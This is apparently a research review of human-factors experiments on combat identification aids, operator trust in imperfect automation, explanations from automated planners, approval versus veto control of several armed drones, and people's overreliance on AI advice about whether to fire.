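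Suppose nine friendly soldiers in ten have a working transponder, and a soldier points the rifle at each of 100 people in turn:

| People in the area | "Unknown" reports | Share of these that are enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 enemies, 50 friends | 55 | 91% |
| 20 enemies, 80 friends | 28 | 71% |
| 20 enemies, 60 friends, 20 civilians | 46 | 43% |

The aid is equally good in all three rows. An "unknown" report is ten times as likely from an enemy as from a friend, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of enemy against friend by ten. In the second row, those odds rise from 1:4 to 2.5:1, a 71% probability of enemy rather than friend. The report doesn't change the odds of enemy against civilian, because neither ever answers.

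If a false engagement matters ten times as much as a missed enemy, the shooter needs odds of at least 10 to 1 that the target is an enemy before firing. The first row barely reaches those odds and the other two fall short, so in those two the shooter needs more evidence, such as a clear view of a weapon.

The word "reliable" can make this worse. An instructor who calls the aid 90% reliable may mean that nine in ten friends answer it, but a soldier may think that nine in ten "unknown" targets are enemies. In the third row, that is more than double the true share.

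### Telling shooters how good the aid is

Kogler (2003), in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, tested a rifle-mounted combat identification aid with live ammunition. Twelve military police soldiers fired at pop-up targets, ten hostile and five friendly in each scenario. Hostile and friendly targets had different camouflage patterns. The soldiers shot without an aid, with one that was always right, and with one that was right 60% of the time. They wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light.

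The aid's reliability and the darkness of the goggles both significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the effect of each depended on the other. Neither significantly affected how many enemies they missed, but Kogler tested only twelve soldiers and could easily have overlooked a moderate effect. Surprisingly, consulting the aid did not meaningfully slow the soldiers down.

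Kogler varied how reliable the aid was. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, also varied whether shooters knew its reliability. Twenty-four people did a simulated identification task with and without an aid whose reliability changed, and the researchers told half of them how reliable it was.

They measured reliance by how far each person's response criterion moved when the aid was available. Someone who relies heavily on the aid's "unknown" response needs little further evidence before firing. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their criterion more appropriately than those who had to work it out for themselves. This is fairly direct evidence that a one-sentence statement of a machine's reliability can improve decisions to fire.

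A shooter who learns that "unknown" targets are often friends should hold fire more often. A commander who accurately tells soldiers how reliable a mediocre aid is should therefore expect more missed engagements as well as fewer false ones. The additional misses are not in themselves a sign that the briefing failed.

Participants who believed the aid was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. Belief and reliance were not correlated, but with 24 participants that could be due to chance. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian military research project on such aids and also concludes that people's trust guided how they used an aid, even when that trust didn't match its reliability. The summary probably covers the same experiments, so it is not independent support. If the finding is right, a soldier can know how reliable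 an aid is and still not use that knowledge when deciding whether to rely on it.

A reliability figure given in a briefing is also fixed, while the aid may become less reliable behind a wall or among trees. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, tested displays that showed the aid's current reliability as well as its answer. The displays showed reliability as either a pie chart or a mesh pattern that broke up as reliability fell. They either combined identity and reliability in one symbol or showed them separately.

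Participants relied on the aid more appropriately with the combined symbol. They were also better at telling friends from enemies (higher d′) with the mesh than with the pie chart. In a second experiment, which showed still scenes briefly, this advantage appeared only when the aid was less reliable. The improvement in d′ is the more valuable result because it allows people to mistake fewer friends for enemies and fewer enemies for friends. The experiments don't establish why the mesh worked, but it may be easier to take in while aiming.

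Similar results exist for devices that point out targets instead of querying them. According to Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*, an automatic detector helped soldiers find targets regardless of its bias, especially when they knew how much to trust it.

But knowing about a fault does not always help. In another simulated infantry task, a map of friendly positions lost most of its value when it ran ten seconds late, whether or not participants knew about the delay. Someone who knows the map is late can rely on it less, but still doesn't know where the friendly soldiers have moved since.

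### Missed targets and false alarms

A reliability figure also does not show which kinds of mistakes a machine makes. Designers of a target detector, like human shooters, have to choose a threshold and accept either more false alarms or more missed targets.

Researchers who study alarms distinguish two responses to an alarm system. *Compliance* means acting when the machine raises an alert. *Reliance*, in this narrower sense, means taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance because operators believe the alerts less. Misses should reduce reliance because operators have to keep searching, which leaves less time for other tasks.

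The evidence for this division is mixed, as Chen and Terrence (2008) explain in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*. Some experiments on drone displays supported it. In a later experiment, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, apparently because people who heard too many stopped trusting the machine altogether. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) reports an experiment in which people searched images for enemy targets after an aid had given its advice. It concluded that no single process explained operators' trust.

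Chen and Terrence tested both kinds of mistake, false alarms and misses, in a job that the US Army was considering at the time. Its planned tank crew had three soldiers, none of them assigned to operate the platoon's ground robot, so the gunner seemed most likely to do it. Participants looked for targets around a simulated vehicle while also handling a robot and answering messages. A red dot on the screen or a vibration on the body indicated the direction of hostile targets. For some participants the cues often came when there was no target, and for others they were often missing when there was one.

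Participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention suffered more from false alarms than from misses, and the reverse was true for those who rated themselves poor at it. Perhaps people who are confident in their attention stop trusting a machine that gives false alarms and then ignore its correct alerts too. People who struggle to switch between tasks may depend on alerts and fail to notice what the machine has missed. Whatever the reason, no alert threshold would suit all gunners equally well.

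An earlier experiment by the same researchers raises more concern about civilian safety. Reliable cues helped participants find more hostile targets, but participants noticed fewer neutral figures, which the machine did not cue. This was probably because they looked around less between cues. A drone operator with an excellent target detector could also overlook people standing next to the target. The operator could not learn of this risk from the detector's accuracy rate, because the detector would have made no mistake.

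### One detector with five reliability figures

Chen and Terrence also cite a widely used rule, based on an analysis of earlier studies, that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, studied detectors at and just below that limit. Their 130 participants viewed pictures from simulated drones at 100 sites, with ten seconds per site. For each site, they had to report whether a person appeared in any of four pictures while using a joystick to keep a drifting circle centred on another display. A detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" for each site.

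The detector was 62%, 64%, 66%, 68% or 70% reliable, depending on the group. In every group, though, it caught 80% of the threats and raised a false alarm at 40% of the harmless sites. Only the number of threats changed. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts:

| Reliability | Threats at 100 sites | "Danger" was right | "Clear" was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 | 18% | 96% |
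| 66% | 30 | 46% | 88% |
| 70% | 50 | 67% | 75% |

An operator in the 62% group could safely believe "Clear" but should have checked nearly every "Danger". Someone who ignored the detector and called every site clear would have been right 90 times in 100 but would have missed every threat. In the 70% group, "Danger" was usually right and "Clear" was wrong one time in four. A briefing that gave only the overall reliability would make these detectors sound almost the same. A more useful briefing would say how often each kind of report is right on a road like the one in the current mission, but this requires an estimate of how many targets there are, which may be wrong.

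### How trust changes with experience

Chung and Yang's participants rated their trust in the detector after every site, having just learned whether it had been right. The researchers fitted a simple model in which each person has a store of good experience, α, and a store of bad experience, β. Expected trust is

**α ÷ (α + β)**

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person.

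Chung and Yang found three patterns of trust. They call 91 participants "Bayesian decision makers" because their trust changed steadily, as the model predicted. Another 25 were "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low, and 14 were "oscillators", whose trust rose and fell sharply. In the model, with the average values for the Bayesian decision makers, trust starts at 0.64 and reaches 0.66 after 100 sites at 66% reliability. With the average values for the disbelievers, it starts at 0.18 and falls to 0.15, because each failure counts about fifteen times as much as a success.

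| Group | Followed the detector without checking | Detection score (of 500) | Tracking score (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 42% | 387 | 695 |
| Disbelievers | 18% | 402 | 562 |
| Oscillators | 40% | 375 | 712 |

Disbelievers checked the pictures much more often, but their detection scores were not significantly higher, and they did considerably worse on the tracking task. Their distrust was reasonable with a detector this poor, but it gained them little because tracking earned twice as many points as detection. If a wrong "Danger" report could have killed someone, the same behaviour would have looked far better. The label "Bayesian" describes only how a participant's trust changed, not whether they checked the right reports.

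Chung and Yang used personality and attitude questionnaires to predict which group a person would belong to, and the prediction was right 70% of the time. Because 70% of all participants were Bayesian decision makers, predicting that group for everyone would have been about as accurate overall, although it would never have identified a disbeliever or an oscillator. The overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the questionnaires would help in selecting operators.

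Professional operators might learn how reliable a machine is faster than students do. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 US Army operators of the Gray Eagle and Shadow drones in the Army's simulator. Each operator spent an hour searching a crowded civilian area for an important target while also confirming or rejecting a new system's alerts about armoured personnel carriers. For half the operators, 90% of the alerts were correct, and for the other half, 70% were. The operators reported what they saw but did not decide whether to attack it.

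Neither of the two main trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. Wilson and colleagues had expected a large effect and planned for 34 participants, but the pandemic limited them to 22, and the effect they found was tiny. On two individual questions, operators with the better system rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it when they were unsure. These answers are not very convincing evidence of a difference in trust, because the two questions were picked out after the full questionnaires had shown none.

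The report's summary gives more weight to fatigue. Trust differed sharply between the accurate and the inaccurate system among the most tired operators, but hardly at all among the least tired. However, this analysis splits 22 people into six groups, some of which must have been very small. All 22 had also come to the laboratory in the evening after a working day of more than twelve hours, so none were properly rested.

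Much of the result may be due to the difficulty of judging a system's reliability from a few alerts. In ten alerts, the 90% system has a 26% chance of producing two or more false ones, and the 70% system has a 15% chance of producing at most one. Many operators would therefore need dozens of alerts to work out which system they had. If the briefing truthfully stated the system's reliability, they would know at once, which is probably the best argument for disclosure.

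Recent research has focused more on pilots and on conditions that change during a mission. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, study fighter pilots who direct uncrewed combat aircraft from the cockpit with the help of software recommendations. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, argue that people must readjust their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or other sources contradict it. Operators who have been given a reliability figure from earlier tests would still need to make that adjustment themselves.

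### Showing the plan, the reasons and the uncertainty

A reliability figure describes a machine's average performance, so an operator can't use it to tell whether the current proposal is a bad one. Some designers therefore have the software explain each proposal, which researchers call *agent transparency*. A common scheme is based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The software shows its plan at level 1, adds its reasons at level 2, and adds the predicted outcome and its uncertainty at level 3.

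Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, about half of them military. In two similar experiments, participants defended a base with several unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. Software proposed plans for responding, and participants chose the best one based on the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities. The participants were in the loop, but they chose where to send vehicles rather than whom to attack.

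In the first base-defence experiment, participants accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones as the software explained more. Participants in the second also made a higher percentage of correct decisions. The review doesn't give the percentages at each level of explanation, so it's unclear whether adding uncertainty helped as much as adding reasons.

Only nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and their results were split between improvement and no effect. Among the experiments in which people responded to proposals, only one measured it. Participants in that experiment scored higher on SAGAT's questions but did not rate their own awareness higher on the SART scale.

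Extra information did not usually overload people. Only two experiments found higher workload, one measured by how long people's eyes rested on the display and the other by ratings that may have reflected how much text they had to read. The others that reported workload found no change or a reduction. Response times varied more, with some participants answering faster with explanations and others more slowly.

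The most discouraging result came from licensed nuclear plant operators, who noticed fewer problems and checked less when one program ran the whole plant and its explanations appeared on separate screens. The operators responded faster and noticed more problems when individual pieces of equipment showed what their automatic controls were doing. The separate screens may have drawn attention away from the plant. This fits the rifle experiments, in which a combined symbol worked better than two separate ones, and it matters for drones because a panel of explanations can easily compete with the video for the operator's attention.

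Most of the other participants were students or members of the public, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The benefits were also clearest when people responded to proposals or supervised and could intervene. Results were unclear when people only watched, which is what an operator on the loop does most of the time if the drones rarely need stopping.

### Better judgement or more agreement

An explanation can help an operator spot a bad proposal, or it can make every proposal sound more convincing. Counting how many good proposals operators accept cannot separate these effects. Suppose software makes 100 proposals, of which 60 are right:

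| Effect of the explanation | Right proposals accepted | Wrong proposals rejected | Wrong proposals accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 48 | 24 | 16 | 1.1 |
| Operators agree more readily | 54 | 17 | 23 | 1.1 |
| Operators judge better | 54 | 28 | 12 | 1.8 |

The second and third rows match on correct acceptances, but if the proposals are attacks, the second row contains almost twice as many false engagements as the third.

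The base-defence results are encouraging by this test, because correct rejections also rose. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the same pattern in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, and none in which decisions got worse. In another experiment, however, airline pilots who received explanations of proposed diversions did less checking of their own. Less checking saves time when the proposal is sound, but it can also be the start of automation bias.

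These results may not carry over to a machine that labels a target "hostile". In the planning tasks, the explanation often contained the facts participants needed, such as how long each vehicle would take to arrive, and participants could compare those facts with their assigned goals. Every experiment in the review also compared less information with more, so the benefit may have come from the extra facts rather than from insight into the software. An explanation such as "shape matches a rocket launcher, 92%" gives the operator little to check. Enlarging the part of the image that produced the match would be more helpful, because the operator could then see whether the object had the handles of a stretcher.

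Explanations from several machines at once are harder still. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed participants 90-second recordings of four unarmed drones on a search. The drones reported events, such as mist or a person on the ground, and explained their responses. Some of the reports were false. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one of five recordings, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

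When two drones reported events at the same time, 64% of the workers understood both after brief explanations and 48% after detailed ones. With about sixteen people per recording, the difference is only two or three people. The workers' use of the video is more informative. When one drone reported something, more than 80% looked at its video or wanted to, but when two did, only about 20% looked at both videos. The rest relied on at least one drone's report without looking at its video.

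Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their study shows only that people often miss a drone's mistakes. Five of the seven experienced viewers accepted a drone's false report that it had found a person. Online workers answered 23% of the questions about that recording correctly, against 62.5% for a recording in which the drone correctly reported mist. However, the two recordings showed different events, and no group saw the same false report without an explanation, so the study can't isolate the explanation's effect.

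Their design also saved space by giving detailed explanations only when a drone's confidence was low. This is sensible if high confidence usually means the drone is right. In one recording, a drone reported mist in clear weather with high confidence, so the screen omitted the details, and only two of the seven experienced viewers noticed the mistake.

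## Experiments on approving or vetoing the strikes of several drones

An operator who has trouble watching two drones' videos at once may still have to decide on two attacks at once. Researchers call human-in-the-loop control *management by consent*, because the machine waits for approval, and human-on-the-loop control *management by exception*, because the machine acts unless the operator stops it.

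In most of the experiments below, one person supervised four simulated vehicles, and in several of them the person also decided whether to fire. None of the experiments varied what participants were told about the enemy.

### Four drones and nineteen targets

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, ran the experiment that comes closest to comparing approval with veto. Twelve people at MIT each supervised four armed drones on a simulated raid against air defences. Nine were Air Force officers or officer cadets, and nine had some flying experience.

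The drones flew planned routes by themselves. Each mission lasted 30 minutes and had 19 targets, each with its own deadline. A ten-second window for arming the weapon came just before a twenty-second window for firing it. Arming and firing each took three to seven seconds.

The plan kept changing. New targets and threats appeared, a drone broke down, or a message ordered the operator to leave a target alone. Everyone flew a slow mission with seven such changes and a fast one with thirteen, sometimes two or three within a minute. The number of changes set the tempo, and three people worked at each of four levels of support:

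| Level | What the operator saw | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of targets and times | Kept the table up to date | Operator |
| Passive | The same information as a coloured timeline | Drew the timeline | Operator |
| Active | The timeline, with busy periods highlighted | Suggested delaying particular targets | Operator |
| Super active | The timeline, with countdowns | Armed and fired unless stopped | Computer |

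When a drone reaches its target and starts circling, the operator at the manual level compares the table with the clock, selects the drone, and presses "arm" and then "fire". The passive timeline makes it easier to see when to do this, and the active one also warns the operator if two drones will need attention at the same time. If the operator is busy elsewhere, nothing happens at any of the three levels, and the target's deadline passes.

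At the super active level, a yellow box appears up to 30 seconds before the drone arms its weapon, and a red one before it fires. Each box has a countdown and a cancel button. The drone attacks unless the operator presses the button or removes the target from the drone's route.

The experiment therefore compares a veto with firing by hand. Mitchell and colleagues left out management by consent in the strict sense, in which the computer proposes an attack and waits for approval. They describe two earlier studies by Heath Ruff and colleagues that compared consent with a veto (management by exception). The first, with one, two or four drones, found that consent had advantages. The second found no difference in performance, apparently because people given a veto usually carried out the computer's proposal themselves before the countdown ended. When the researchers shortened the countdown in a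 follow-up, workload rose and performance fell, as one would expect if a veto is useful only when people have enough time to use it.

### What the veto improved

Operators with a veto had the highest average performance score, which was based on points added for destroyed targets and damage photographs and subtracted for mistakes. However, differences as large as those among the four levels overall would arise by chance about 8% of the time. In the fast mission, operators with a veto scored significantly higher than those at the active level but not those at the other two levels. In the slow mission, scores did not differ significantly between levels.

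The active level did worst, although many designers expect a system that offers advice and leaves the decision to a person to work best. Its highlighted busy periods tempted operators to rearrange the whole schedule by asking headquarters to postpone targets. Headquarters approved a request made *t* seconds before the deadline with probability

**1 − e^(−*t* ÷ 450)**

Under this formula, a request has a 49% chance of success five minutes ahead but only 12% with one minute left. Operators knew that early requests were more likely to succeed, but they did not know the formula, and many kept making requests until the last moment while other drones waited. The veto therefore appears better partly because one of the alternatives was weak.

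Operators with a veto also received higher ratings for understanding the current situation. The researchers had planned to measure this understanding with twelve questions per mission, but dropped the answers because these did not match the ratings, which were based on behaviour such as missing targets or leaving drones circling. A computer that fires on time leaves fewer drones circling whether or not the operator is watching, so a good rating partly reflects the software's performance. Operators with a veto answered the questions about as slowly as those at the manual level, which suggests that they had little attention to spare.

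### Eight wrong strikes

According to the report's summary, the veto level had "a greater number of catastrophic events", in which a drone destroyed a friendly target. The description of the method defines these events more narrowly, as strikes on targets that a new order had removed from the list. To prevent one, the operator had to notice a red message with a warning sound and act on it in time, but did not have to tell friend from enemy. The error is therefore similar to the early strikes in the MIT priming experiment.

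Eight such strikes occurred, one in the slow missions and seven in the fast ones. Each person had about two chances to make the mistake in the slow mission and three in the fast one, or 60 chances for all twelve people across both missions. The higher tempo probably caused more wrong strikes, since a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

The comparison between levels is much weaker. The three operators with a veto correctly cancelled the attack in 13 of about 15 chances and made two wrong strikes (13%). The other nine people made six wrong strikes in about 45 chances (also 13%).

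The claim that the veto was more dangerous comes from comparing it with the passive and active levels in the fast mission. The published ranking and test results are consistent with two wrong strikes with the veto, one each at the passive and active levels, and three at the manual level. One fewer wrong strike with the veto would have removed the difference. Even if all 15 chances for a wrong strike with the veto were independent, two mistakes would be compatible with a true error rate from 2% to 40%. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 chances at each level, or 40 people with five chances each.

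Mitchell and colleagues suspect that operators with a veto became complacent, because they left firing to the computer without watching it closely. That is plausible and would be a case of automation bias. But operators at the manual level made at least as many mistakes, even though they pressed both buttons themselves. The researchers suggest that these operators were overloaded or had fallen into a routine, like the students in the hallway who kept pulling the trigger. The numbers are too small to confirm either explanation.

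The ranking of the levels could also easily change if wrong strikes were penalized more heavily. A wrong strike deducted 45 points, the value of an average target, so hitting one more target made up for it. If the penalty were ten times as large, one wrong strike would take away more than a third of a perfect score.

### How many drones one person can serve

Researchers often estimate the number of vehicles one person can supervise from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long each intervention takes. The estimate is

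**(neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1**

If a drone can be left alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 20 seconds, one operator can supervise four drones. The operator attends to drone A from 0 to 20 seconds, B until 40, C until 60 and D until 80, by which time A has been alone for 60 seconds and needs attention again. This schedule leaves the operator no time to rest, answer a message or take a second look at anything.

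It also assumes that the drones take turns. Suppose that all four announce an attack at once, and each will strike in 30 seconds:

| Drone | Operator starts looking | Operator decides | Result with a 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 20 s | In time |
| B | 20 s | 40 s | 10 s too late |
| C | 40 s | 60 s | 30 s too late |
| D | 60 s | 80 s | 50 s too late |

With the human on the loop, three drones attack before the operator has finished checking their targets. Those drones hold fire if the human is in the loop instead, and any hostile target exposed for only 30 seconds escapes.

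Even when alerts do not arrive together, an operator whose average workload looks comfortable can make many vetoes too late. If the four drones together raise an average of one alert a minute at random moments, and the operator handles the alerts in order, the operator is busy only a third of the time. Standard queueing theory still implies that about 21% of the decisions will come after the 30-second limit. If the operator is busy 70% of the time, which researchers often treat as the upper limit for good performance, the share rises to about 57%.

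Mitchell and colleagues add to the formula the time a drone waits in a queue and the time it waits for the operator to notice that it needs help. If the drone in the example waits 10 seconds in a queue and 30 seconds to be noticed, one person can supervise only 60 ÷ (20 + 10 + 30) + 1 = 2 drones.

In their experiment, unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the slow mission and 72% in the fast one, while queues caused 5% and 11%. The researchers conclude that more capable drones will not remove the limit on how many a person can supervise, because the person still has to keep track of events. This is probably right, but the exact shares are uncertain because the researchers classified a wait as unnoticed when it fitted neither of the other categories. Some of these operators may have seen the problem and put off dealing with it.

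Overloaded operators coped in different ways. One left a drone circling for more than seven minutes and missed three targets as a result, but kept two others closely on plan. Another tried to keep all four drones going, but left one circling for nearly five minutes, flew another through a threat area, and missed targets with the remaining two. This operator improved after giving up on one drone. Neglecting a drone can therefore be sensible if it will wait for orders, but is dangerous if it will attack unless somebody stops it.

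The right number of vehicles per operator also depends on the job. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which Navy personnel managed up to twelve simulated Tomahawk missiles, which need much less guidance than drones. *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army review by Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), objects that neglect and interaction times are useful only if supervisors can predict when vehicles will need attention, and in combat they often can't. Some researchers have therefore tried to help operators choose what to look at next. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, by Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), starts from the risk that an operator will turn to a high-priority task too late.

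### Four hours with four targets

Operators may also have too little to do. Several hours of uneventful searching can precede an attack, and 30-minute missions full of alerts provide little evidence about how operators perform in those hours. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) had people supervise four vehicles for four hours on a slower version of the simulator from the MIT priming experiment. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and the software revealed only one target an hour. Operators had to identify each target and approve every missile launch, so the human was in the loop.

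Hart tested 39 people and obtained complete data from 30. Participants sat three to a room, each with a separate mission, and could eat, read magazines, use their phones and the internet, and talk to each other. The software prompted them for a decision about its schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. Hart chose these intervals to keep people busy about 15%, 10% or 5% of the time, respectively.

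Participants were distracted for most of the four hours, and their attention to the task fell over time. All three groups also gave themselves extra work, moving towards a similar level of activity well above what the task required. Participants who paid more attention performed better, especially at tracking targets. The best performers either concentrated intensely or stayed engaged by switching between the mission and other things. Frequent video game players did worse at destroying hostile targets.

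Hart concluded that low workload does not necessarily reduce performance. Some results were better than in an earlier, busier experiment and some were worse, but the comparison is imprecise because the earlier missions lasted ten minutes and had ten targets. Participants also identified targets from simple symbols, and the score for destroying hostile targets measured only how many they destroyed and how quickly. A distracted participant could therefore score well even if they would miss a wrong label in the fourth hour.

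In two studies of air traffic monitoring that Hart cites, people became slower to spot conflicts between aircraft, and missed more of them, over two hours. Predator crews work shifts of 8 to 12 hours. In another study she cites, 92% of pilots reported moderate to total boredom.

### Up to 50% better with human guidance

People can also improve on what the machines would do alone. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* describes a 2011 experiment by Cummings, How and colleagues that used a planner without a central computer. Each of four vehicles bid for tasks according to how much the task would improve its own schedule, and the highest bidder took the task. This method is fast and keeps working if a radio link is lost. As in the MIT priming experiment, operators could send vehicles to neglected areas and change the proposed schedules.

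The researchers compared people who worked with the planner to one "perfectly obedient" operator, who accepted every plan and never suggested a place to search. These people found up to 50% more targets than the obedient operator. They also covered up to 30% more ground when new plans arrived every 30 or 45 seconds, but did not cover significantly more when plans arrived every two minutes.

The 50% figure is a best case, because the comparison used only 9 of the 31 participants. These nine looked at new plans when the software prompted them and changed about 30% of those plans. They performed better than the other 22, who ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes. The average gain across operators using this planner is likely to be smaller unless training can get most of them to work like these nine.

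Human guidance made no significant difference to the number of hostile targets destroyed (p = 0.97). The paper describes the experiment as "human-on-the-loop", but operators had to approve each missile launch, so by the definitions in this report the human was in the loop. Once an operator had labelled a target hostile, the armed drone followed it and waited for permission to fire, so human judgement could improve little at that stage. The experiment supports letting people redirect a search, but the published measures don't include strikes on the wrong target, so they don't show whether human approval makes an attack safer.

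### Four teammates that label friends and enemies

A 2022 experiment comes closer to that question, although nobody fired. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had people work with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along possible convoy routes. The team had to mark each figure as friendly, enemy or neutral and then choose a route without enemies. Everyone flew four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy. The drones found figures at every level, and the levels differed in how the figures received their labels:

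- *Manual*: the person chose the label without help.
- *Advice*: the drone suggested a label, and the person still had to select one.
- *Consent*: the drone filled in the label, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- *Veto*: the drone filled in and confirmed the label, and the person could correct it afterwards.

This "veto" gave participants no countdown, so if the drones had been armed, participants would have learned about an attack only after it had happened. In each mission, the drones mislabelled two figures and missed two more. Participants knew that the drones were right about 90% of the time.

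| Level | Targets correctly marked | Workload (of 100) | People who chose a wrong route (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

People were more accurate and had less stress and a lower workload with consent or veto than at the other levels, and the two did not differ significantly from each other. Human supervision is supposed to catch the drones' mistakes, but with the veto people left more wrong labels uncorrected than at any other level, and they also found fewer of the figures that the drones had missed.

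The overall accuracy does not show this clearly because most of the drones' labels were already right. If the score covered all 26 figures in a mission, the drones alone would have labelled 22 correctly, or 84.6%. In that case, supervision under the veto improved the result by only about one figure per mission, although the drones had made four mistakes.

There were too few wrong routes to rank the levels, and each person had little chance to show whether they could catch wrong labels, because the single mission contained only two. Rebensky and colleagues left out six people with unusual trust ratings or numbers of photographs taken by hand, and analysed 41. Those six may have been the people most inclined to over-trust or distrust the drones. A larger problem for weapons research is that the accuracy score does not separate friends marked as enemies from enemies marked as friends.

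The result still favours consent over this kind of veto, because people corrected more mistakes with consent at almost the same workload. It does not show that consent would remain better after several hours or with a far more reliable machine, since people might then approve labels out of habit.

### A teaming trial from 2026, and the step to swarms

*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested pilots who each flew one simulated fighter with a drone. They attacked ground targets without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with an AI assistant that offered to take over height and direction. The assistant did not judge whether a target was hostile. The experiment involved human-machine teaming, but not supervision of a swarm.

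| Condition | Missed strikes | Workload (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI assistant | 8.3% | 12.6 |

The trial thus measured more than workload, but the table of results has no entry for strikes on wrong targets. An assistant that frees a pilot to fire on time should reduce missed strikes, but the pilot may not use the extra time to check the target.

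Even the reduction in missed strikes is uncertain. The percentages would fit a very small sample, with 8, 3 and 2 misses in 24 planned strikes. Pilots also flew the conditions in the same order, from no help to the assistant, and then repeated the sequence. The mission changed only in details such as map coordinates and call signs, so practice could explain much of the improvement. Paul and colleagues present the work as a pilot study for a new simulator, and it is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as evidence that such an assistant makes attacks safer.

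Operators would need a different kind of control to supervise a real swarm. If twenty drones each propose an attack within the same minute and the operator needs twenty seconds to check each target, the checks take almost seven minutes. Barnes and colleagues describe one alternative, a program called RoboLeader that monitors several vehicles and sends the operator suggested changes. In experiments with a simulated convoy, short explanations of these suggestions reduced people's misuse of the automation, but superfluous information worsened their performance.

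Such a supervisor could reduce twenty alerts to one, but a single click might then authorise attacks on twenty trucks after the operator has looked at two of them. An experiment on swarm supervision would therefore need to record what happened to every truck, including the harmless ones, because the number of clicks and the operator's workload could both be low while the drones were attacking the wrong targets.

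## Experiments on AI advice about whether a target is hostile

An operator who approves attacks on twenty trucks after looking at two relies on the software's classification of the other eighteen as hostile. Researchers have tested how readily people accept this kind of classification for a single target. Participants saw some evidence themselves, received advice from a machine or a person, and then identified the target or decided whether to fire.

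The researchers chose the advice, so they varied information about the enemy, much as Taylor varied the dispatcher's message. In most of the experiments, participants also made simulated decisions to fire, but nobody supervised several vehicles. In the largest experiments, the advice was right only about half the time, no better than chance, so these experiments can show how far people follow useless advice but not whether they can tell it from good advice.

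### A robot that disagreed half the time

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a simulated drone that visited 12 places. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage after a drone strike. At each place, they saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four had a tick for enemies, and four had a wavy line for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say which mark it had carried.

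A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. In fact it did not process the images, and it disagreed with the participant in half the trials, regardless of which answer was correct. The participant identified the target again, heard whether the robot still disagreed, and decided whether to fire a missile. The human was in the loop, since no missile was fired without that decision. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right.

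| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 US adults online |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Identifications changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Missile decisions against the first identification when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
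| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. In the second, people changed their identification in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid and in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box. The 65.1% figure is more relevant to drone operators, who usually see a label on a screen.

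### How much accuracy the advice cost

The drops to 53.8% and 41.3% apply only to the trials in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people nearly always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. Over all trials, accuracy fell to roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second, losses of about 9 and 12 percentage points. People in the second experiment were therefore little better than guessing. In the first experiment, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.65, assuming that people confused enemies and allies equally often.

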